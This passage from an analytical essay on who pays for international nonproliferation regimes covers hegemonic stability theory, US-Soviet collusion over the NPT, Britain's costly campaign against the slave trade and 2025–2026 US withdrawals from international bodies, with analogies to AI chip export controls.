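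Much of his evidence concerns allies. The United States threatened West Germany, South Korea and Taiwan with isolation or worse if they built nuclear weapons, and rewarded them with protection if they did not. When South Korea was arranging to buy a French plutonium extraction plant in the mid-1970s, American officials warned that the purchase would endanger loans for power reactors and the alliance itself, and Seoul canceled it in 1976. Washington also pressed Britain to give up its bomb or place it under American control, and lobbied other governments to join the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty, a campaign that Rebecca Davis Gibbons traces in *The Hegemon's Tool Kit*.

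The case also rests partly on American cooperation with the Soviet Union. The two rivals helped create the IAEA, shared intelligence about countries trying to build the bomb, and negotiated the nonproliferation treaty together. American officials asked Moscow to join in striking China's nuclear facilities. If the United States had cared only about containing the Soviet Union, it would hardly have worked with Moscow to keep the bomb from West Germany.

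Gavin returned to the subject in *Rethinking the Bomb* (2019), which compares American policy with the theory of the nuclear revolution. The theory holds that nuclear weapons are excellent for deterring invasion and nearly useless for anything else. By that reasoning, the United States should have settled for a small arsenal and worried little as other countries acquired their own. Instead it built very large and accurate forces, in great part to convince distant allies that it would defend them, so that they would not want bombs themselves. Gavin counts expensive security commitments, sacrificed geopolitical interests and even war among the burdens of inhibition.

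The policy seems to have worked. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, far fewer than most experts in the 1960s expected. Anderson et al. (2023) also judge the strategies collectively successful, but warn that their foundations are weakening. They point out that some of the tools conflict. Civilian nuclear cooperation gives Washington leverage over a country's program, but also gives that country skills it could use to build a weapon.

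#### What the critics said

Four scholars reviewed Gavin's article and other new work on nonproliferation in *Article Review Forum 68* on H-Diplo, an online network for diplomatic historians. Maddux (2017) wrote the introduction. None of the reviewers denied that the United States had worked hard to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. They disagreed with Gavin mainly about how consistently it had done so, and why.

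Leopoldo Nuti objected that American policy changed course in the 1960s. In the late 1950s, the United States had started to share nuclear weapons with its NATO allies, partly to keep them from building their own. A congressional committee found in 1960 that this had left American control of some weapons in Europe dangerously weak. Gavin attributed the later shift to China's nuclear program and West German interest in the bomb. Nuti thought the main cause was the Soviet Union's growing ability to destroy American cities, which made sharing too risky because Washington now needed tight control over every weapon that might start a war. He also noted that the United States usually put larger strategic aims ahead of nonproliferation when the two conflicted. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, for example, the Bush administration made a nuclear deal with India, which had never signed the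 Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Hal Brands found Gavin's case compelling overall but cited Pakistan as an example of the same problem. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, the United States needed Pakistan's help. Harold Brown, President Carter's defense secretary, said Washington still objected to Pakistan's nuclear program but "will now set that aside for the time being."

Julia Macdonald worried that the concept of inhibition was too broad. If it includes civilian nuclear cooperation, nuclear weapons on allied territory and plans for a shared NATO force, it is hard to say what it excludes. Elisabeth Roehrlich suspected that officials and scholars stress the consistency of American policy when that suits a political purpose. In the 1960s, background papers for the nonproliferation treaty claimed that every administration since 1945 had tried to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, but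 they left out Atoms for Peace, the Eisenhower program that spread nuclear technology around the world.

These criticisms weaken Gavin's claim about consistency more than his claim about motive. A government that opposes proliferation for its own advantage can be expected to make an exception when another advantage is larger, as the United States did with Pakistan. It made a similar exception for Britain, sharing weapon designs from 1958 and later selling missiles to the British, because it valued the alliance and expected to keep a good deal of influence over how Britain used them.

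The motives are hard to separate, though. A West German bomb would have reduced American control over events in Europe, but it might also have started a war that killed people everywhere. American opposition to it fits either a wish for freedom of action or an ordinary interest in shared safety. The years since 1991, with the Soviet threat gone and the United States unrivaled, might make the two motives easier to tell apart. But in *Roundtable XI-21* (Rovner, Miller and colleagues, 2020), which discusses Gavin's 2020 book, the former Pentagon official James Miller complained that Gavin barely covers that period.

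### How a private gain changes the decision

In the earlier example, the regime is worth 100 to the world and costs 40. A leader that gets 30 percent of the benefit refuses to pay for it because it would lose 10. But suppose that keeping the technology from others also preserves a lead worth 15 to the leader alone, through higher profits, stronger armed forces and more freedom to act abroad. The leader would then get 45 in benefits for 40, so it would pay, even though it cares no more about the other states than before. If the lead were worth less than 10, it would still refuse.

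Passing on the bill can have the same effect. With no lead to protect, the leader would still build the regime if it could collect more than 10 from the others. In general, it pays when

sB + P + R > C,

where B is the total benefit, s is the leader's share of it, P is its private gain, R is what it collects from other states and C is the cost. Olson's condition is the special case in which P and R are both zero.

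A leader with this motive doesn't need to be generous to pay, but it will pay only for the parts of a regime that benefit it more than they cost. Suppose the regime has two parts. Export controls cost 25 and provide 60 of the total benefit, while production caps that also bind the leader cost 15 and provide the other 40. The leader gets 18 from the export controls as its ordinary 30 percent share and another 15 from staying ahead, so it pays the 25. It refuses to pay for the caps, which would bring it only 12 for a cost of 15 and also reduce its lead, although the world would gain a net 25 from them. If other states insist on both parts or neither, the leader will reject the whole regime if the caps would reduce the value of its lead by more than 5.

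American officials have described chip controls as a way to protect their country's advantage. In September 2022, three weeks before the first broad controls on chip sales to China, National Security Adviser Jake Sullivan said that the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in certain technologies, including advanced chips. A policy with that goal needs no international authority and gives Washington no reason to accept caps of its own.

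The leader will also sell exemptions. For example, a buyer might offer it 12 for permission to get around the controls. The sale reduces the regime's total benefit by 20, of which the leader bears 6, and reduces the value of its lead by another 3. The leader gains 3 overall, while the other states together lose 14 in protection. Washington's decision to take a share of the revenue from some chip sales to China, instead of blocking them, looks a lot like such a sale. Buyers can also offer something other than money, as India and Pakistan did with strategic help.

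Finally, a lead is valuable partly because somebody else is behind. Suppose that the leader's main rival gains 12 from the regime's shared safety but loses 15 from being held back. The rival is better off without the regime, so it will smuggle, build its own factories or retaliate, all of which raise the leader's enforcement costs. The leader's net gain in the example was only 5, so if the rival's resistance raises those costs by more than 5, the leader will again refuse to pay for the regime.

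## The view that a few powers must pay together

A rival that loses from a nonproliferation regime will spend money to undermine it, but a rival that gains from one may help pay for it. In the running example, the regime is worth 100 to the world and costs 40, and a leader that gets 30 refuses to pay for it alone. Suppose its main rival gets 20 and would also refuse to pay for it alone. Together they get 50, so they can cover the cost and come out 10 ahead, even if every other country free rides. If they split the cost in proportion to their benefits, the leader pays 24 for a net gain of 6, and the rival pays 16 for a net gain of 4.

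These two states form a k-group, the smallest set of states that would gain by providing the good together even if all others free ride. The economist Thomas Schelling used the letter k in the 1970s for the number of people who must join a common effort before joining is worthwhile. Olson's privileged group is a k-group in which k is one.

### Snidal and the declining leader

*The limits of hegemonic stability theory* (Snidal 1985) argues that cooperation does not need one dominant state. It separates two versions of the theory. A benevolent leader, like Kindleberger's, pays for the shared good itself and lets others free ride. A coercive leader, like Gilpin's, makes the others contribute, much as a government collects taxes. The theory owes much of its appeal to the idea that everybody gains from leadership. Small states clearly gain under a benevolent leader. They also gain under a coercive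 leader if it taxes them less than the good is worth to them, but a state strong enough to collect the tax may also be strong enough to raise it above that.

Both versions assume that the good is a public good and that the other states cannot organize to provide it. Snidal thought that the first assumption confined the theory to a limited range of issues, and that the second was probably false even there. Large states are few, they watch each other closely, and each can make its contributions depend on what the others contribute.

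A leader's decline may then lead a rival to share the cost. Suppose the regime costs 40, and the leader gets 45 of the benefit and the rival only 5. The leader pays the whole cost for a net gain of 5, and the rival has no reason to contribute. If the leader's share falls to 30 and the rival's grows to 20, neither will pay alone, so the rival must pay part of the cost or have no regime. If it pays, the regime survives with two states funding it.

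The effect can be larger when governments choose how much to spend. When the pair acts together, it spends like one state with half of the benefit. By the formula for a leader that pays alone, the pair spends 0.5², or 25 percent, of the efficient amount, while the leader by itself would spend 9 percent. The table compares three ways of dividing the same half of the benefit between a leader and a rival. The last column again sets β to 10, so the efficient amount is 100.

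| Leader's share | Rival's share | Spending without a deal | Spending with a deal | Joint gain from the deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 5% | 20% | 25% | 0.25 |
| 30% | 20% | 9% | 25% | 4 |
| 25% | 25% | 6% | 25% | 6.25 |

Under the formula, a leader with share s₁ that acts without a deal has a net gain of s₁²β², and a rival with share s₂ gains 2s₁s₂β² without contributing. With a deal, their combined net gain is (s₁ + s₂)²β². The difference is s₂²β², so for a given β, the value of a deal depends only on the rival's share. If all the other countries are tiny, the leader has almost nothing to gain from organizing them.

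The table also shows how much Snidal's result depends on the two powers reaching an agreement. A decline from 45 percent to 30 percent raises spending from 20 to 25 with an agreement and cuts it to 9 without one.

The leader and the rival may well fail to agree on terms. In the middle row, the leader spends 9 on its own and the rival gets 12 in benefits without paying. With a deal, they spend 25 together and the rival's benefit rises to 20. Under a proportional split, the rival would pay 10 and be left with 10, so it prefers to free ride. Because the leader's threat to stop spending is not credible, as Olson thought, the rival will pay no more than the 8 it gains from a deal, and the leader must pay at least 17.

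The rival had less bargaining power in the earlier case, where the regime either cost 40 or did not exist, because it could not free ride on a partial regime. Partners should therefore be easier to find for a regime that is useless when half built, as controls on chip factories may be.

#### Hovi and Rasch's correction

Hovi and Rasch (1986), in *Hegemonic Decline and the Possibility of International Cooperation*, agreed with Snidal's conclusion but thought his defense of it was unsound. They replaced his model with one they considered better founded, and found that both small states and the leader itself may gain from the leader's decline.

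The running example shows how a leader could gain from its own decline. With a share of 45 it paid the whole 40 and kept 5, while with a share of 30 and a partner it paid 24 and kept 6. Small states can gain when spending varies, since countries that hold the other half of the benefit would get 50 under the pair, compared with 45 under the larger leader. But the leader and the small states don't necessarily both gain. When spending varies, the leader's net gain falls from about 20 to between 9 and 13, so it has good reason to resist its decline even if the world is better off for it.

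### Keeping a deal going after hegemony

In a 1982 article, Robert Keohane sketched an explanation of how cooperation survives a leader's decline, which he developed in his book *After Hegemony* (1984). He accepted that American power had helped build the institutions of the postwar economy but denied that they needed a hegemon to keep them running.

Keohane started from the prisoner's dilemma. If two governments face it once, both will cheat. If they expect to meet many times, each may cooperate because by cheating today it would lose the other's cooperation tomorrow. For that threat to work, they have to agree on what counts as cheating, and each has to notice when the other does it. They also have to bargain over each new problem. All of this takes a lot of resources, and it takes more when each side suspects the other of hiding something.

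International institutions reduce these costs. An inspectorate lets a hundred governments share one set of reports instead of each running its own spies. Standing rules settle in advance what is allowed, and regular meetings let a government trade a concession on one issue for a gain on another. A government that breaks one rule also risks its reputation for keeping the others. Suppose the pair in the middle row of the table would gain 4 from a deal, but negotiating and checking it would cost them 5. They would not make the deal on their own, but they would if an existing institution did the same work for 1.

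Keohane also thought that institutions are harder to create than to maintain. Governments may keep one they would not agree to build today, because they have already done most of the work of setting it up and starting again would take a lot of effort. Cooperation could therefore outlast the dominance that created it, at least for a while.

He tested the argument on trade, money and oil, where American dominance had weakened by the 1970s. His example of an institution that appeared after hegemony had faded is the International Energy Agency, which rich oil-importing countries founded in 1974 after the Arab oil embargo. The agency did little to stop its members from bidding prices up during the oil shock of 1979. It did better when war between Iraq and Iran interrupted supplies in 1980, encouraging members to use their stocks instead of rushing to buy. *From Traditional to Institutionalized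 Hegemony* makes a similar case for the summits of the leading industrial countries, which began in 1975. It argues that a group of great powers can stabilize the world economy together, but only with an institution that shapes how its members behave.

Keohane's evidence is limited because his main cases involve American allies that relied on American troops for protection. Their governments had reasons to cooperate that a rival would lack. Institutions also cannot make members pay, and both the United States and China have often paid their dues late.

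### Which partners a leader chooses

Keohane left open who would pay to create an institution. Stone, Slantchev and London (2008), in *Choosing How to Cooperate*, built a model in which the leader makes that decision, chooses its partners, and decides how much to ask of them.

In each round of the game, the leader names a group of contributors and a level of effort. Every member makes the same effort, but a larger state's effort produces more of the shared good. If a member cheats, the whole group stops contributing for several rounds and then starts again. A state will stay in the group only if it gains more from continued cooperation than from a round of free riding followed by the punishment. This condition fails first for the smallest states, because their own contributions hardly change what they receive. The more effort the leader demands, the larger a state has to be to stay in.

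A small cheater can safely ignore the threat to stop everything, because stopping hurts the leader more than carrying on without the cheater. The problem gets worse as the leader grows, because everyone else's contribution matters less to it.

Stone and his coauthors simulated 2,000 random sets of countries for each of 25 kinds of world, ranging from many small states to fewer, more equal ones. They varied the leader's size from about a third to half of the other countries' combined size. In the worlds with many small states, larger leaders demanded about 60 percent more effort, and the contributing group shrank from 44 percent of the other countries' combined size to 32 percent. Where the other countries were more equal, it shrank from 62 percent to 54 percent. In this model, a leader's decline widens participation, which supports Snidal's view for a different reason.

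#### Shutting out free riders

The leader can also spend resources to make the good excludable, which ends free riding. Stone and colleagues found that larger leaders are more willing to do this because they lose the most from free riding. They point to the United States in the 1930s, which had recently become the dominant economy and preferred bilateral trade deals. On their account, the open institutions of the late 1940s were an exception, created because the Soviet threat made it too dangerous to leave allies poor.

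Where exclusion is too costly, a large leader may build an institution that helps members discover and punish cheating sooner. The pair in the table shows why speed matters. Suppose the leader pays 19 and the rival 6, so that each gains 2 a year from the deal. By secretly paying nothing, the rival would gain about an extra 3.4 a year until somebody noticed, then lose the 2 every year afterward. Over ten years, the rival would lose far more than it gained if inspectors caught it after one year, but it would come out ahead if they took four.

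In this model, large leaders build institutions because their size makes it hard to hold a group together, not because they can better afford them. But the very largest leaders prefer exclusion even when they could build an institution.

These results rest on some strong assumptions. The model requires equal effort from every member and keeps countries' sizes fixed, so no rival overtakes the leader. A repeated game of this kind also has infinitely many possible outcomes, and the researchers selected those they found realistic. For AI chips, which a supplier can withhold fairly cheaply, the model points toward a club of contributors rather than a treaty open to everyone. American policy so far looks more like a club.

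### How the superpowers colluded over the bomb

The nuclear regime is the best evidence that two rivals can share the burden of nonproliferation. *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Coe and Vaynman 2015) combines two common accounts of that regime. In one, the Non-Proliferation Treaty was a grand bargain in which most countries agreed not to build the bomb in exchange for peaceful nuclear technology and a promise of disarmament. In the other, it was a cartel in which the United States and the Soviet Union forced everyone else to go without the bomb. Coe and Vaynman argue that each account is half right and that neither arrangement could have worked without the other.

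In their game-theoretic model, most states prefer a world where few countries have the bomb, and will hold back if they expect the others to. A few want the bomb regardless. Coercing those few is worth the cost only because the rest comply willingly. Suppose that 15 countries could build a bomb and that it costs 5 to coerce each of them. Coercing all 15 would cost 75, more than the 50 that the two superpowers gain from the regime. If 12 comply willingly, coercing the other three costs only 15.

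The willing countries' promises also depend on this coercion. A government that has promised not to build a bomb may change its mind when its neighbor starts on one, and each new nuclear state gives others a reason to reconsider. Without enforcement against the three, the superpowers might soon face most of the 15.

The superpowers also have to enforce nonproliferation together. If Washington punishes a country while Moscow supplies it with reactors and promises to defend it, the punishment puts a much heavier burden on Washington and may achieve nothing. A superpower that polices its own allies while the other arms its friends also weakens its own side. Collusion lets the two share the burden and keeps each from exploiting the other.

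#### The negotiation

Coe and Vaynman write that the superpowers could have pursued a treaty as early as the 1950s, but each saw advantages in helping some allies toward the bomb. The Soviet Union gave China nuclear assistance until 1959. The United States helped Britain and considered the Multilateral Force, a fleet of missile ships with crews from several NATO countries. France tested a bomb in 1960 and left NATO's military command in 1966, and China tested one in 1964 after quarreling with Moscow. Coe and Vaynman argue that the trouble France and China caused made both superpowers more willing to pay for enforcement.

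The central question in the NPT talks was what nuclear states could share with their allies. Article I forbids nuclear states to transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone. Article II forbids the other members to receive or build them. PIR Center's *Negotiations on Articles I II of the NPT* (2025), a Russian study, concludes that Washington and Moscow settled both articles between themselves. The Soviet Union could largely decide for itself, but the United States also had to bargain with its allies, so its positions were always a compromise between the two sets of talks.

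The United States made the decisive concession when it gave up the Multilateral Force, because Moscow would not accept a treaty that left room for West Germany to share control of nuclear weapons. In return, Moscow did not challenge the American weapons already based in allied countries, which remained under American control. Washington showed the Soviets its interpretation of the treaty on this point, and they raised no public objection. In August 1967 the two governments presented identical drafts to the disarmament conference in Geneva, with the article on inspections still blank. Coe and Vaynman call this collusion because the superpowers reached their understanding in private, sometimes disguised it, and made other countries bear much of the burden.

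The grand-bargain half of the theory has a harder time explaining why the other countries accepted the treaty. Eliza Gheorghe, reviewing new research in *Forum, No. 8* (Gavin, Gheorghe and colleagues, 2015), highlights the historian Dane Swango's finding that the treaty's promise of peaceful nuclear technology cost Washington little, because it continued existing US aid policy. But countries can comply willingly without much payment. The Carnegie Endowment (2010) notes that a country could do without its own bomb if it was certain that its superpower ally would protect it from the other superpower. Many governments also had no interest in building a bomb if their neighbors would not.

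#### The enforcement record

Coe and Vaynman found support for their theory in data they collected on how the superpowers reacted when countries refused to join the treaty or failed to comply with it. They also documented the superpowers jointly pressuring reluctant governments and withholding help and reassurance from each other's troublesome clients.

Two cases illustrate this cooperation. In August 1977 Moscow told Washington that South Africa seemed to be preparing a nuclear test site in the Kalahari Desert. American satellites confirmed it, and Western pressure led South Africa to abandon the test. In 1985 the Soviet Union was offering North Korea power reactors but insisted that it join the Nonproliferation Treaty first. North Korea joined but later built a bomb.

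Coe and Vaynman concluded that the regime had substantially reduced proliferation, although earlier studies had found otherwise. The numbers are at least consistent with their conclusion. According to the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008), American intelligence warned in the mid-1960s that as many as 15 countries had incentives to build the bomb, and only five more countries have built one since the treaty. But nobody knows how many of the others would have built one without the treaty.

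Other research supports the idea that willing compliance depends on what governments expect of each other. Kaplow (2014) studied violations of the nuclear rules and found that a regime's past record strongly affects whether states comply later. Kaplow (2015) argues that some violators escape punishment because enforcers look at which nuclear agreements a country has joined to judge what its government wants and whether punishment is likely to change its behavior. This way, enforcers can avoid spending money on hopeless cases.

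#### Doubts about the theory

In the H-Diplo forum that Maddux introduced, Leopoldo Nuti disputed the motive. He thought the Soviet Union's main worry had always been West Germany, not trouble with China. He also thought, as in his criticism of Gavin, that mutual vulnerability did more to bring the two powers to an agreement. He accepted that they had colluded once they agreed on the wording of Article I. His objection is compatible with the central claim, but it makes the case harder to generalize, because few pairs of rivals both fear the same country and can destroy each other.

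Nuti also complained that the theory sorts countries into nuclear and non-nuclear and misses the gray areas between them. Superpowers were often lenient with their own friends. He cites research by Balazs Szalontai, who found that a Soviet diplomat had said an Indian or Pakistani bomb would cause no serious tension, while West German nuclear weapons "would definitely evoke the danger of World War III." When India tested a nuclear device in 1974, Moscow did not criticize it, partly because a nuclear India might help to balance China. The Americans were later just as ready to make an exception for Pakistan.

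Elisabeth Roehrlich asked how the theory accounts for earlier cooperation, such as the creation of the IAEA in 1957 and the partial ban on nuclear testing in 1963. Both happened before the date when Coe and Vaynman say the superpowers changed their minds, which suggests that the change was more gradual.

Julia Macdonald wondered whether the argument could explain why the United States has gone on enforcing the rules since the Soviet Union collapsed, a burden she thought was increasingly heavy for one country. *A subtle call to greatness* presents the strongest evidence that one power can be enough. In 1995 American diplomats outmaneuvered most of the world's governments and won a permanent extension of the treaty, which the two superpowers together had not managed during the Cold War. But by then the treaty had well over 150 members, an inspectorate and a quarter century of precedent, and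 Russia also supported the extension. The episode fits Keohane's claim that regimes are easier to keep than to create, but it is weak evidence on whether one power could have built this one.

### When rivals fear each other's gains

All of these arguments are based on what each state gains from a deal. In 1988 the political scientist Joseph Grieco argued that governments also care about how much their rivals gain, because a richer rival may later become a more dangerous one. A state might therefore turn down a deal that would make both sides better off.

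In the running example, the leader gains 6 and the rival gains 4. If the rival minds each unit of that gap more than twice as much as it values a unit of its own gain, it will refuse. The two can fix this by changing the split so that the leader pays 25 and the rival 15. Each then gains 5, and there is no gap.

If a regime's purpose is to hold back the rival, dividing the burden differently can't make it work for both powers, because the leader gains from staying ahead roughly what the rival loses. A deal between rivals should therefore concentrate on restraining third countries. The nuclear nonproliferation treaty did this while letting both superpowers keep their arsenals, and the Soviet stockpile kept growing until the mid-1980s.

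Robert Powell and Snidal both replied to Grieco in 1991. Powell argued that states worry about a rival's gains when the rival could use them in an attack, so the worry fades when war is too destructive to be worth starting. Snidal found that the worry hinders cooperation most when only two large states matter, and that this effect weakens quickly as others join them. His reasoning implies that the Cold War should have been one of the worst settings for cooperation, yet the superpowers agreed on the treaty. Powell's explanation fits this case better, since nuclear weapons had made war between the superpowers close to suicidal.

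Limits on the superpowers' own weapons were much harder to negotiate. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman attribute this to the risks of inspection. Inspections thorough enough to verify that a country is complying may also reveal where its weapons are and how to destroy them. Inspecting a reactor in a third country does not expose either superpower's weapons.

American chip controls mainly target China, so they would have to change considerably to become a deal of this type. A joint regime would have to leave both countries' leading companies mostly alone and concentrate on keeping dangerous capabilities from everyone else. It is an open question whether China would want that, as Macdonald noted of nuclear controls. *Working with the Adversary* (2023), a study by the American defense research center CNA, called near-term prospects for nuclear cooperation with Russia and China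 dim. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* argues that such cooperation would still serve all three countries, and that their rivalry is eroding the system their cooperation once supported.

Washington and Beijing have begun to talk about AI, but no third country alarms both of them as West Germany once alarmed Moscow and, to a lesser degree, Washington. The closest equivalent may be a terrorist group or a small hostile state that could use AI to design a virus. Both governments would have reason to pay to prevent that, and they could do so without either falling behind the other.

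## The view that domestic politics decides

Washington and Beijing may both have good reason to help keep AI out of terrorists' hands, but either may still decline to pay. The arguments so far treat a state as a single actor that weighs its gains and losses. In practice, a government answers to companies, legislators and voters who gain and lose different things, and it cares about some of them more than others. If these domestic pressures decide whether a state pays, a country may pay under one government and refuse under the next, even if its international position stays the same.

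Suppose that, for the leader that gains 45 from a regime costing 40, chip companies bear 25 of the cost as lost trade and taxpayers bear the other 15. A government that counts everyone equally will pay, because the country comes out 5 ahead. If it instead counts each dollar the companies lose as $1.50, the cost becomes 52.5 and it will refuse. It will refuse whenever it counts each of those dollars as more than $1.20.

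The leader that gains only 30 should refuse. But suppose that 10 of the 30 goes to a bloc of voters who pay none of the cost and whose support the government needs to stay in office. If it counts their gains more than twice, it will pay. In general, a government pays when

Σ wᵢ(bᵢ − cᵢ) > 0,

where bᵢ is what group i gains, cᵢ is what it loses, and wᵢ is the weight the government gives it. With equal weights, this is the same test as before. An election can change the weights overnight while the gains and losses stay the same.

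Nobody can directly observe how much weight each domestic group carries in a decision, and anyone who infers the weights from the decision itself can explain any decision. A fairer test is a case where paying clearly left the country as a whole worse off and the record shows who insisted on it.

### Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade

Kaufmann and Pape (1999), in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action*, studied Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade, which they considered the most expensive moral campaign any state had waged abroad in modern times. British ships carried 52 percent of the slaves taken across the Atlantic between 1791 and 1805, and British colonies grew 55 percent of the world's sugar with slave labor. Parliament nevertheless banned the trade for British subjects in 1807 and freed the colonies' slaves in the 1830s.

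Britain expected other countries to follow. Most agreed in principle but did little, so Britain spent decades bribing and threatening them. The Royal Navy kept squadrons off West Africa, South America and the Caribbean, but it could legally stop a foreign slave ship only if the ship's flag country had agreed to searches, so slavers switched to the flags of countries that had not. An average of 525,000 slaves per decade still crossed the Atlantic between 1811 and 1850. Brazil began enforcing its ban in 1850, after a short undeclared war with Britain, and Cuba stopped imports in 1867.

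Kaufmann and Pape estimated the yearly cost to Britain, averaged over 1808–1867.

| Loss | Share of national income |
|---|---|
| Patrols, courts and diplomacy | 0.05% |
| Compensation to slave owners | 0.09% |
| Customs revenue | 0.08% |
| The slave trade itself, including supplies to traders | 0.55% |
| Exports to West Africa | 0.17% |
| Exports to the British West Indies | 0.54% |
| Shipping sugar | 0.23% |
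| Higher sugar prices in Britain | 0.24% |
| Total as printed | 1.78% |
| Actual sum of the lines | 1.95% |

The two totals differ by 0.17, which is the figure listed for exports to West Africa. Kaufmann and Pape may have left those exports out of the sum because the slave-trade line already covers goods sold to slavers, but they don't say so. About three quarters of the full sum is forgone trade. About 5,000 Britons also died in the campaign, mostly of disease.

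The campaign against slavery cost almost everyone in Britain money. Merchants, shippers and manufacturers lost business, and consumers paid more for sugar. Taxpayers paid for the navy and for £20 million in compensation to slave owners, which was projected at the time to require raising taxes by 4 percent for ten years. The middle-class Protestants who led the campaign paid too. The winners were the slaves themselves and the sugar growers of the East Indies and Egypt.

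#### Why strategy does not explain it

French and American critics suspected that Britain was using the patrols to control the seas. Kaufmann and Pape found no such benefit. The naval bases in West Africa were thousands of miles from the important trade routes, and British trade with Africa in other goods did not grow as some campaigners had promised.

By the late 1830s, denying slaves to Cuba and Brazil mainly raised sugar prices for British shoppers. Britain might have wanted to do so to protect its own colonies' sugar from competition, but the planters who would have benefited had lost their political influence. The campaign against the slave trade also made Britain less safe. A quarrel over searches of French ships helped sour relations with France in the 1840s and pushed Britain toward Russia, its main strategic rival.

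The British knew they were paying for abolition, since its opponents publicized the costs at every stage. In Sheffield, 769 cutlers petitioned against the slave trade as early as 1789, even though they expected to lose exports to Africa.

#### How a small bloc prevailed

Kaufmann and Pape trace the decision to about 30 members of the House of Commons, nicknamed the Saints, who would not compromise on slavery. Most of their supporters were Dissenters, Protestants outside the Church of England such as Quakers, Baptists and Methodists. Many Dissenters believed God punished whole nations for their sins. They saw the planters, the aristocracy and the established church as parts of one corrupt system, so they thought ending slavery would help save England, and the cost seemed minor by comparison.

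The thirty Saints in Parliament were too few to pass a law, but the planters had only about as many committed votes, so both sides depended on the two large parties. Tories who feared revolution wanted to look responsive to the public, and abolition threatened their power at home less than electoral reform did. The Whigs wanted broad reform, and abolition was the most they could get. Kaufmann and Pape call the result a "saintly logroll." In an ordinary logroll, two factions trade votes on each other's favorite issues. The Saints agreed among themselves only about slavery, so they had no united vote to trade on other issues, and a party that helped them gained little except association with a popular cause.

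After 1832 the bloc's power came from voters. Electoral reform that year enfranchised many middle-class Dissenters, who then made up an estimated 21 percent of the electorate. In the elections from 1835 to 1857, the two main parties were 4 to 16 percentage points apart, so a government that lost the Dissenters would probably lose office. In 1841 the Whig government proposed to end the duties that favored British colonial sugar over slave-grown foreign sugar. Thirty-three Whig members deserted it, and it fell. In 1850 Parliament defeated a motion to withdraw the African squadron.

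#### Doubts about the British case

The 1.8 percent figure is probably too high. The £20 million went to slave owners, many of whom lived in England, so much of it was a transfer from some Britons to others. The figures for lost trade are harder to judge, because Kaufmann and Pape do not show how they calculated them. A merchant who gives up the slave trade can put his ships and money into something else, and the country then loses only the difference in profit.

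Most of the cost also came from Britain's own restraint. The patrols, courts and diplomacy aimed at other countries cost 0.05 percent of national income. Kaufmann and Pape compare this with the 0.23 percent that rich countries gave in untied foreign aid between 1975 and 1996. Britain therefore accepted heavy losses itself but spent rather little on making others stop, though those efforts also led to most of the deaths and the quarrels with other powers.

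Eric Williams offered a competing explanation in 1944, arguing that the sugar colonies were already declining and that abolition served British capitalism. Kaufmann and Pape answer that historians now regard this as discredited, and British colonies' share of world sugar was rising before 1807. The effect of Britain's naval victory at Trafalgar in 1805 is harder to dismiss. The Commons narrowly defeated abolition bills in 1804 and 1805 and passed one in 1807, when Britain was much more secure. Its command of the seas may have made the campaign affordable.

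Later research gives more support to the claim that domestic politics mattered than to the claim that governments merely feared losing votes. *The British War on Slavery* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, describes a study by Gwee and Tan of the parliamentary votes on ending Britain's patrols against the slave trade. They found that ideology, meaning principled opposition to the trade, best explained who voted to keep the patrols.

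Kaufmann and Pape built their theory from a single case, which they chose because it was so extreme. They acknowledge that this case cannot show how widely the theory applies.

### The American case for refusing the bill

Since 2025 the United States has been close to the opposite case. Its share of the world's wealth and military power barely changed between 2024 and 2025, but a new administration had very different ideas about what the country should pay for.

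Stephen Miran, then chairman of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, explained the reasoning in an April 2025 speech, *CEA Chairman Steve Miran Hudson Institute Event Remarks*. He said that the United States supplies the world with two public goods. One is military protection, and the other is the dollar, along with the Treasury securities that foreigners hold as savings and rely on when they trade with each other. American taxpayers pay for the protection. He argued that foreign demand for dollars keeps the currency too strong, which makes American exports expensive and has led to the loss of factories and jobs.

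Miran wanted the United States to keep supplying both goods and other countries to help cover the cost. He suggested that they could accept American tariffs without retaliating, buy more American products, spend more on defense and American weapons, build factories in the United States, or "simply write checks to Treasury." Gilpin's leader also charges for the order it maintains, but Miran added a complaint about who bears the burden at home. He conceded that foreign demand for dollars keeps American borrowing costs low, but those gains don't necessarily go to the workers who lose their jobs because of a strong dollar. Even if the country gains overall, a government that depends on those workers' votes may refuse to keep paying.

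Miran's critics think the United States gains a good deal from issuing the world's main currency. Khazanah Research Institute's *Trump Wants World to Subsidise US Empire* points to cheap borrowing and other benefits, which economists call the exorbitant privilege. Phenomenal World (2025) argues that officials like Miran are wrong to blame the dollar's strength on its central role. Miran also claimed that foreigners largely pay for tariffs, and that China had paid for those of 2018 and 2019. But economists Mary Amiti, Stephen Redding and David Weinstein found that American buyers paid nearly all the cost of the 2018 tariffs.

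#### Leaving 66 organizations

On January 7, 2026, President Trump ordered the government to withdraw from 66 international bodies, 31 of them part of the United Nations. *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), in the Federal Register, lists the main UN climate treaty and the International Cotton Advisory Committee, but not the IAEA or the Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which inspects chemical plants and stockpiles.

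One body on Trump's list, the Science and Technology Center in Ukraine, works directly on nonproliferation. Canada, Sweden, Ukraine and the United States agreed in 1993 to set it up, and the preamble of their agreement, reprinted in the National Research Council's *Agreement to Establish a Science and Technology Center in Ukraine* (1996), states the need to stop the spread of weapons expertise. The center paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do civilian research so that they would not sell their knowledge to a hostile government. According to Euromaidan Press' *Trump cuts US from nuclear non-proliferation center* (2026), it has put more than $470 million into nearly 2,400 projects over three decades, and the European Union will keep funding it. The list also includes the UN Register of Conventional Arms, to which governments report their trade in tanks, warplanes and other major weapons,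 but that is closer to arms control than to nonproliferation.

Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that "the era of writing blank checks to international bureaucracies is over," according to RBC-Ukraine. Two unnamed Western officials told the Kyiv Post that leaving the Ukrainian center could make sensitive materials less secure. Former American officials writing in Just Security agreed that many UN bodies badly need reform, but argued that a superpower cannot know in advance which minor body will matter for its security.

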